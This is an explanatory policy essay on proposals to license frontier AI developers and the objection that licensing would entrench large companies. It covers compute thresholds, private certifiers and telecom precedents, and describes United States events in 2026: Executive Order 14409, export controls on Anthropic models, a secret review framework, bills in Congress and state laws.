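*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early argument for regulating frontier AI. It described three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor found. Safeguards may fail after release, because users keep looking for ways around them. And models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can copy and run) with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. The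 paper suggested licences for releasing frontier models, and perhaps for developing them, as one of several tools.

Congress has not passed a licensing law. The states that have acted rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. The debate has continued, and the proposals have become more varied.

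### What the proposals would license

| Proposal | What would need permission | Who would decide | Closest older arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each model | Training it, releasing it or both | A government agency | Medicines |
| Licences tied to computing power | Training runs above a set size | A government agency | Section 214 permission to build telephone lines |
| Rules for large companies | Nothing in the mildest version, operating at all in the strictest | A government agency | Supervision of large banks |
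| Competing private certifiers | Acting as a certifier | A government commission | Credit-rating agencies |
| An industry body under federal oversight | Depends on the body's rules | The body, subject to its supervisor | Professional licensing boards |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring approval at three points: before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it sells access online. The paper draws on three American agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The FDA oversees a drug from the laboratory through human trials and monitors it after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI developer would have to make its case for safety before training began.

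Mark and Scher expect that courts would allow such a system, even if they treated it as a restriction on speech, provided that applicants had procedural protections. They are more worried that an agency could not write rules as fast as the technology changes. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI if the government copied it unchanged. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but developers may update an AI model every week, and customers connect it to other software. In earlier work, Carpenter used a model to show how an agency can favour the first entrants without being captured.

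In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) instead proposes tying the rules to the amount of computation used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers would at first only notify the government of a planned training run above the threshold. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. To find secret runs, auditors could send coded problems to random chips in large data centres, since a chip busy with something else would not return a solution in time. A company that refused to take part could not buy chips in large numbers.

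This plan assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the assumption was already failing in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which did better when it spent more computing power on answering each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also hard to measure, because regulators would have to decide whether to count things such as failed runs or the computing power spent on producing artificial training data. Belfield accepts that better algorithms could make his plan much less attractive.

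Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead. In their example, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They point out that some dangers do not come from any single model, since a spy might steal a company's algorithms or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. They also reject a trigger based on dangerous abilities, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. They leave the obligations open, which could range from regular disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants, so their approach might or might not involve a licence. They concede that it would miss smaller firms if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

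*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to audit AI developers. Such bodies are now often called independent verification organisations. Each would have its own technical standards, and a developer could choose one to audit it every year or decline to take part. Developers that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

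Since developers would choose their own certifier, they might all pick the most lenient one. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But it also gives the commission a reason to hesitate, because revoking the licence of a certifier used by most of the industry would punish developers that had done nothing wrong. The SEC's experience with credit-rating agencies suggests that a few certifiers might also dominate the market. Three agencies still received most of the revenue long after Congress had made it easier for others to register.

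By June 2026 Ball had combined the two approaches. According to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework.

The proposals closest to the old professional boards would let the industry regulate itself under supervision. An essay in Lawfare recommends the model of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, suggested an "industry-backed" organisation that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies moved in this direction by publishing a voluntary commitment, described in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). The Supreme Court's requirement of active supervision in the North Carolina dental case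 applies to state boards, but it would be a useful test here too.

### The case for a licence

The case for requiring permission in advance rests mainly on harms that nobody can undo. Governments usually regulate after a disaster. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress passed its main banking reform after the 2008 crisis only once unemployment had peaked. Aviation and banking recovered from those disasters, but supporters of licensing fear that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could escape its developer's control, and that a rule written afterwards would be too late. A leak of a model's weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall every copy.

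Lawsuits are a poor substitute when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and a $30 million test would reveal the danger in time to remove it. The expected damage is $200 million, so the test is worth its cost to society. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that in court, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it would save money by skipping the test. Requiring the test would solve this problem. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

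Gabriel Weil argues that a stronger liability system could still achieve much of what licensing is meant to, by combining insurance requirements with punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms (summarised in Bullock 2026). Ball doubts this, citing estimates that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. He also does not want judges and juries with no expertise in AI to write its first safety standards. Fines are also a weak deterrent for large technology firms, whose penalties the AI Now Institute describes as "little more than a budget line". The FDA has a stronger hold over drug companies because they cannot sell a drug without its approval.

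Voluntary certification does little for this kind of harm because, as in Friedman's example of an epidemic, it falls mostly on strangers.

Supporters also argue that a licence for frontier AI would affect far fewer people than a licence for hairdressers or plumbers. Belfield estimates that five to ten companies matter worldwide. He expects each to do only one or two frontier training runs a year, and compliance to cost a small fraction of what development does. In the example above, the $30 million test would add 3% to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion and nothing to those of a start-up below the threshold.

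### The entrenchment objection

Within weeks of Altman's testimony, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. They also argued that the cost of training would soon fall too far for anyone to police these developers, so licensing would delay them by a few years at most. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

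They also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products depended on one company's model, a single security flaw could affect them all. If all employers used the same model to screen job applicants, a person it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. A few licensed companies would also have great influence over what their chatbots discuss, and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

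The two arguments are in some tension, because a law that anyone can evade gives licence holders little protection. Both can be right if law-abiding developers obey and others do not. A university might then give up a useful project while a criminal group carried on. How bad that would be depends on how many people could train a dangerous model without a large, visible data centre.

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argues that licensing AI developers invites regulatory capture. In R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, he and Neil Chilson warn that established companies would help design the first rules and would benefit from raising their rivals' costs, and that an agency devoted to one industry may share its interest in avoiding disruption. They also argue that audits of AI are subjective, because there is no scientifically correct way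 to rank privacy, accuracy and safety, and that many audits would be out of date before they were finished. Thierer told TIME that finding unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance.

Delay could matter more than the cost of audits. Suppose a newcomer with no product on the market spends $100 million a month. A three-month review would cost it $300 million, ten times the price of the test. An established company would wait just as long to release its new model, but it could keep selling its old one.

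Ball noted in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. That is less reassuring now that, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), the five most vocal large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all advocate some kind of regulation and some competitors object. But advocating regulation is not the same as advocating licensing, and the public supports regulation too. A Lawfare essay reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress.

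Ball also worries about pressure from outside the industry. Doctors, lawyers and teachers have reasons to fear AI, and a general AI regulator would give them a single place to lobby. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. North Carolina's dentists similarly acted against teeth-whitening kiosks.

As chairman of the FCC from 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that these licences had come to protect the business interests of their holders, who used their economic power to gain political power. Broadcasters had gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop the duties that originally came with a licence. He expects the same from AI licences.

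Wheeler also doubts that licenses would work. During his time at the FCC, it closed illegal radio stations, including one that was a laptop connected to a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thinks freely available models make "pirate AI" just as easy. He proposes a new agency that would set standards for the effects of all AI, from large and small developers alike. His model is the FCC's certification of devices that emit radio signals. For a talking Elmo doll, for example, the FCC limited the signal and left the design to the manufacturer.

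Wheeler's experience is good evidence of how licence holders behave, but weaker evidence of what an AI licence would be worth. Broadcast licences were valuable mainly because only a few stations could use a channel without interfering. Nothing similar limits the number of AI developers. If the government licensed everyone who passed a test, and passing was cheap and quick, holders would earn little or no licence rent. Wheeler's objection applies fully to a licence that is slow or expensive to get, or that depends on an official's judgment of who deserves one.

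### How well the older cases fit

Almost no company can afford to build a frontier model, so a licence requirement would shut out few potential competitors today. The closest case is section 214, which at first kept out few rivals because hardly anyone could afford to duplicate AT&T's long-distance wires. Microwave radio later made long-distance lines much cheaper to build, but MCI had to wait six years for permission. If training costs fall in the same way, a licensing threshold that now covers a few very large companies could cover much smaller ones, unless the law requires regulators to raise it.

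High costs do not make a monopoly inevitable. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, points out that several mobile telephone companies compete in the United States although each had to build an expensive network. Lawrence, then policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saw a greater risk in the products built on top of the models. Bell's local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, in 1982, but only 58% in 1986, after the break-up. An AI developer could use restrictive contracts or an app store to favour its own products, as Bell did with its rules on attachments. A licence that kept out rival developers would make this easier, because companies building products on the models would have fewer models to choose from.

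In the Hush-A-Phone case, AT&T complained that the device made voices on the line fainter. The alleged harms of frontier AI include mass deaths, so the early licensing of doctors and midwives, which seems to have saved lives, is a closer comparison. That precedent supports a basic requirement for developers, but not every later addition to it. But alleging a large harm is not evidence that it is likely, as the Carterfone case showed.

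Under the Part 68 rules, a telephone company could disconnect a device that harmed the network. A similar rule could work for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw or change it, but not for a model whose weights are public. This is a good reason to treat publishing weights more strictly than selling access, but stricter treatment would burden open developers, who are often the main competition for the largest companies.

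Licensed AI developers would still face unlicensed competitors, because Americans can download models from other countries, whereas a foreign telephone company could not run wires through Ohio without permission. Ball cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released strong models despite American limits on chip exports. Foreign and open models would limit what licensed companies could charge, much as uncertified mechanics limit what certified ones can charge. They would also weaken the safety benefit of licensing, since the people most likely to misuse a model could choose an unlicensed one.

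When cable companies began importing distant television stations, the FCC restricted them to protect the local stations it had licensed. Licensed AI developers might seek similar protection through a ban on unlicensed foreign models, and could offer a respectable safety argument for it. Such a ban would make licensing do more for safety and would also make the licences much more valuable to their holders.

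AI licensing compares worst with Part 68 on the quality of its tests. Engineers could define a hazardous voltage and measure it, so a manufacturer knew before it applied whether its telephone would pass. Nobody has an equivalent limit for deception or for help with a biological weapon. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria even for a modest proposal that companies test a model before using it to help build the next one. Ball similarly complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to pass the federal reviews that began in June 2026.

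The closest case is the medical boards of the 1880s, which could reject a diploma because the college was not "reputable". A vague test leaves room for favouritism and may not make anyone safer. The $30 million test in the earlier example was worth its cost because it always found the danger. If it found only one danger in ten, it would prevent $20 million of expected damage, which is less than its cost. A poor test could still delay newcomers as much as a good one.

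Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that outside audits are often limited because private companies control most of the data and computing power needed for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on large developers for information about risks for the foreseeable future, even with stricter rules. The FCC also depended on AT&T's knowledge, and AT&T engineers sat on the National Academy of Sciences panel. That worked because the panel included outsiders and because anyone could use the resulting limits to test a telephone without AT&T's help. AI developers could also help write a test, but a newcomer would need to be able to run it without their permission.

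The ABC case is the closest warning about political pressure on licensed AI developers. Chatbots answer questions about politics, and an official who could withhold a developer's licence could use that power to influence the answers. A vague safety standard would make that pressure hard to prove in court. Large and small developers would both face this danger, and requiring applicants to pay for better tests would not remove it.

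## Government review of frontier AI models in the United States, 2026

In 2026 federal officials began deciding when companies could release some of the most capable AI models to the public, although Congress had passed no law requiring permission. The process started in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House asked the company to limit who could use it, and officials prepared an executive order to make government review of such models routine.

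### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the one significant change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

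The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a review with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
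2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Just Security argued that he could not have lawfully created one anyway, because the order cited no statute that would allow it. The order also gave companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to hurry officials who took too long over a model.

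### The June restrictions

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the restriction as a ban on its use by foreigners. The department did not need the new order to impose the controls, because export controls rest on a separate statute. The controls made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, presumably because it is hard to tell which users of a public online service are foreign.

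Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to open access as fast as it could. The company said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began. Anthropic was also selling a Fable model to the public again by November, when it released version 5.2.

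The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as one system. It argues that OpenAI's consent meant little, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, from the other side of politics, similarly called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", writing for the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve, PYMNTS reported.

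Anthropic faced a legal prohibition, which made the government's permission much like a licence, while OpenAI faced a request that it could in principle have refused. But a request is hard to refuse when it comes from an official who has just used a legal power against a competitor, as ABC's affiliates had found with the FCC.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them, but it objects that outsiders cannot check whether they were legitimate. The Defense Department had been in a contract dispute with Anthropic since February, so officials had a possible motive other than safety.

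### A framework that only some companies have read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the review framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that the government would not broadcast information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The next day White House staff went through the framework with a selected group that also included Meta and Nvidia, and companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

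Public information about the framework comes mainly from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited use of them. Officials from several agencies take part, and they asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

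Two features of the review process add to its burden. While a finished model is under review, its developer cannot fully use it, even for its own work. Because several agencies are involved, no single official is clearly responsible for a delay.

The framework exempts open models. This spares their developers the wait, and many of them are trying to catch up with the leaders. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some open developers still see a disadvantage, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that publish weights did not know whether they could choose to submit a model for review. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

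Many smaller closed developers will fall outside the framework for now because their systems are less advanced. But a company that catches up with the leaders will have to learn the terms while preparing its most important release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have known them since the drafting stage. Some firms that missed the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

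On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Groups that seldom agree signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The signatories warned that sharing the framework with only the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some of it, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and process.

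That distinction is sensible. A published hacking test might help a developer train its model to pass, or show an enemy what American agencies fear. Neither risk is a reason to keep secret the length of the review, the handling of trade secrets or the way a company can dispute a decision. Under the Part 68 rules for telephones, by contrast, any manufacturer could read every limit its device had to meet. The groups' fear of entrenchment is still a prediction. Nobody has yet shown that a small developer lost customers or time because of the framework, and the publicly known restrictions fell on two of the largest companies.

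### Where the framework stands

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of government power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four agencies, complaining that they were applying the framework in secret "pursuant to unknown legal authorities" (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them.

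The refusal came with an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled ceremony. The government cites this draft as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

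Those 28 records run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September. Officials were therefore approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework, and continued afterwards. They withheld the names as confidential business information because the partners came from customer lists that the companies had submitted. This suggests that the largest developers' existing customers got new models first. A security firm that uses a smaller developer's models could fall behind its competitors, so the trusted partners may themselves be protected from competition.

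The government justified withholding the framework partly by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", an exemption for classified information. In August the White House official had implied that the framework was not classified. Either its status changed or he spoke imprecisely, and the public index does not show which.

By early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. The White House continues to call the review voluntary. Trump has also backed a much weaker public arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

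### Bills in Congress

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would license independent verification organisations rather than the developers they check. It has sponsors from both parties, including Representative Lori Trahan, who told Fortune that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", not in the national security apparatus. She was still revising the bill in November.

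Licensing the verifiers would let a newcomer start work without asking the government. The newcomer would still need a verifier willing to check its model at a reasonable price. If a few verifiers dominated the market, as the three credit-rating agencies do, they might serve their largest clients first. Offering a licence to every verifier that met a published standard would reduce that risk.

Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill.

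Dropping the verifiers' licence would make it easier to become an evaluator, but nothing would then stop a developer from hiring the most lenient one. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies of every size from a decision like the one that removed Fable 5. But the test as drafted requires an "imminent" risk, and a model that could help somebody make a weapon next year may not pose one today. The developer also usually holds the strongest evidence about an unreleased model, so the test might protect developers even when the danger is real.

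As a middle course, the Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model. He would have to disclose any use of that power, the developer could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule him.

| Arrangement | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|
| Practice since June 2026 | Export controls or an informal request, with no published standard |
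| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court order, after proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Center for American Progress' proposal | A temporary restriction, with disclosure and review by a court |
| California's law | It cannot, but it can seek fines for breaking the law's requirements |

Senators have been discussing whether to let the government block releases. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline. Whether the government or the developer must go to court first could matter more than the wording of the safety standard. A start-up might run out of money before it won a case, so if the government could block a release first and defend the decision later, the court would need a short deadline to rule.

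Federal bills also differ in how they treat state AI laws. A bipartisan draft that appeared around the time of the June order would have temporarily suspended some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company later called its wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. One national rule would cost a small company less than several different ones. But if Congress suspended state laws before agreeing on a replacement, the unpublished federal framework would be almost the only rule left.

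### State laws without permission

California, New York and Illinois have regulated frontier developers without requiring licences. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

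Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law and goes furthest, because it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state had required one. An audit gives the public some protection against a company that describes good practices but does not follow them. The requirement also makes the supply of auditors important, as the FRONTIER Act would.

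Under these laws a developer can release a model without waiting for official approval, and the state acts only if the developer breaks a duty set out in advance. This removes most of the opportunity for favouritism and most of the delay. However, a state could fine a company for hiding a danger but could not prevent the release. Supporters of licensing would consider a fine too late if the harm could not be undone.

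### Two checks on thresholds

California's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same figure. The states use a threshold because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If tests, reports and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year, for example, they would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million and a larger share at a smaller one.

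| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% |

A threshold keeps the cost of complying at or below 2% of revenue for every company the rule covers. Without one, the smallest company would pay a fifth of its revenue. The largest company still has an advantage over one that has just crossed the threshold, but a cost of 2% is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

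A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million crosses the threshold and takes on $10 million in costs for $2 million in added revenue. It might delay a product to stay below the line, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion would reduce this effect. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up could train a powerful model before selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed trigger, $1 billion a year in research and development spending, would cover that start-up.

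The other common threshold is training computation. California counts a model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

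A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection much more strongly than the single OpenAI model they cited. Outside estimates would not have helped a regulator correct the problem, because they would have suggested that the rule covered more models than it did. In California, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if even one of its models had exceeded the threshold. But if Anthropic counts operations as the law does, the separate duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold.

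A compute threshold can also cover a newcomer's model while exempting an equally dangerous one from an established developer. Suppose the established developer needs 6 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain ability, while the newcomer, with less efficient methods, needs 1.5 × 10^26. A threshold between those figures would cover only the newcomer's model. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 would cover both, but also less capable models from developers with even less efficient methods. The problem gets worse the more progress depends on methods that companies keep secret.

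The NSA's test avoids this problem by measuring what a model can do. However, its limit on hacking ability is secret, so a developer cannot check its model against that limit, whereas it can count operations before training starts. SB 53 partly guards against the problem by requiring a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

### The laboratories' proposals and the charge of capture

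On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before each step. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

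Kaplan's post of 4 December was partly a reply. He offered to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's own perplexity figures, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction.

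Perplexity is a number, an advantage it shares with hazardous voltage in the telephone rules. But the number depends on the text that the model has to predict. If the text is public, a developer can train on it. If it is secret, someone has to hold it and test everyone fairly, and a newcomer would have reason to worry if OpenAI or Anthropic had that job.

A limit of this kind would work against entrenchment by restraining the leaders first and giving everyone else time to catch up. But if the leading companies decided among themselves which safeguards were adequate, they could put newcomers at a disadvantage by choosing safeguards that only they could afford.

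David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, has long suspected AI companies' motives. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, after some developers had asked for government help in slowing down, he asked why they needed permission. He also told CBS that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

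A company can slow down on its own, but it would lose customers to those that did not. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law, which gives them a legitimate reason to want the government involved. Sacks's question is a better challenge to a company that asks for restrictions on others without slowing down itself.

Sacks's charge of capture is plausible in one respect, since Anthropic did write a bill and lobby for it in private. But the bill would not have required developers to get a licence, and safety advocates objected that it was too weak. An industry can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by using it to keep out rivals, and the leaked draft looks more like an attempt to weaken it. The secret framework did give established companies an advantage over newcomers, and the administration Sacks advises wrote it with comments from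 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the administration had restricted models from two of those companies only weeks before, so it is hard to describe the framework as something the industry simply obtained for itself.
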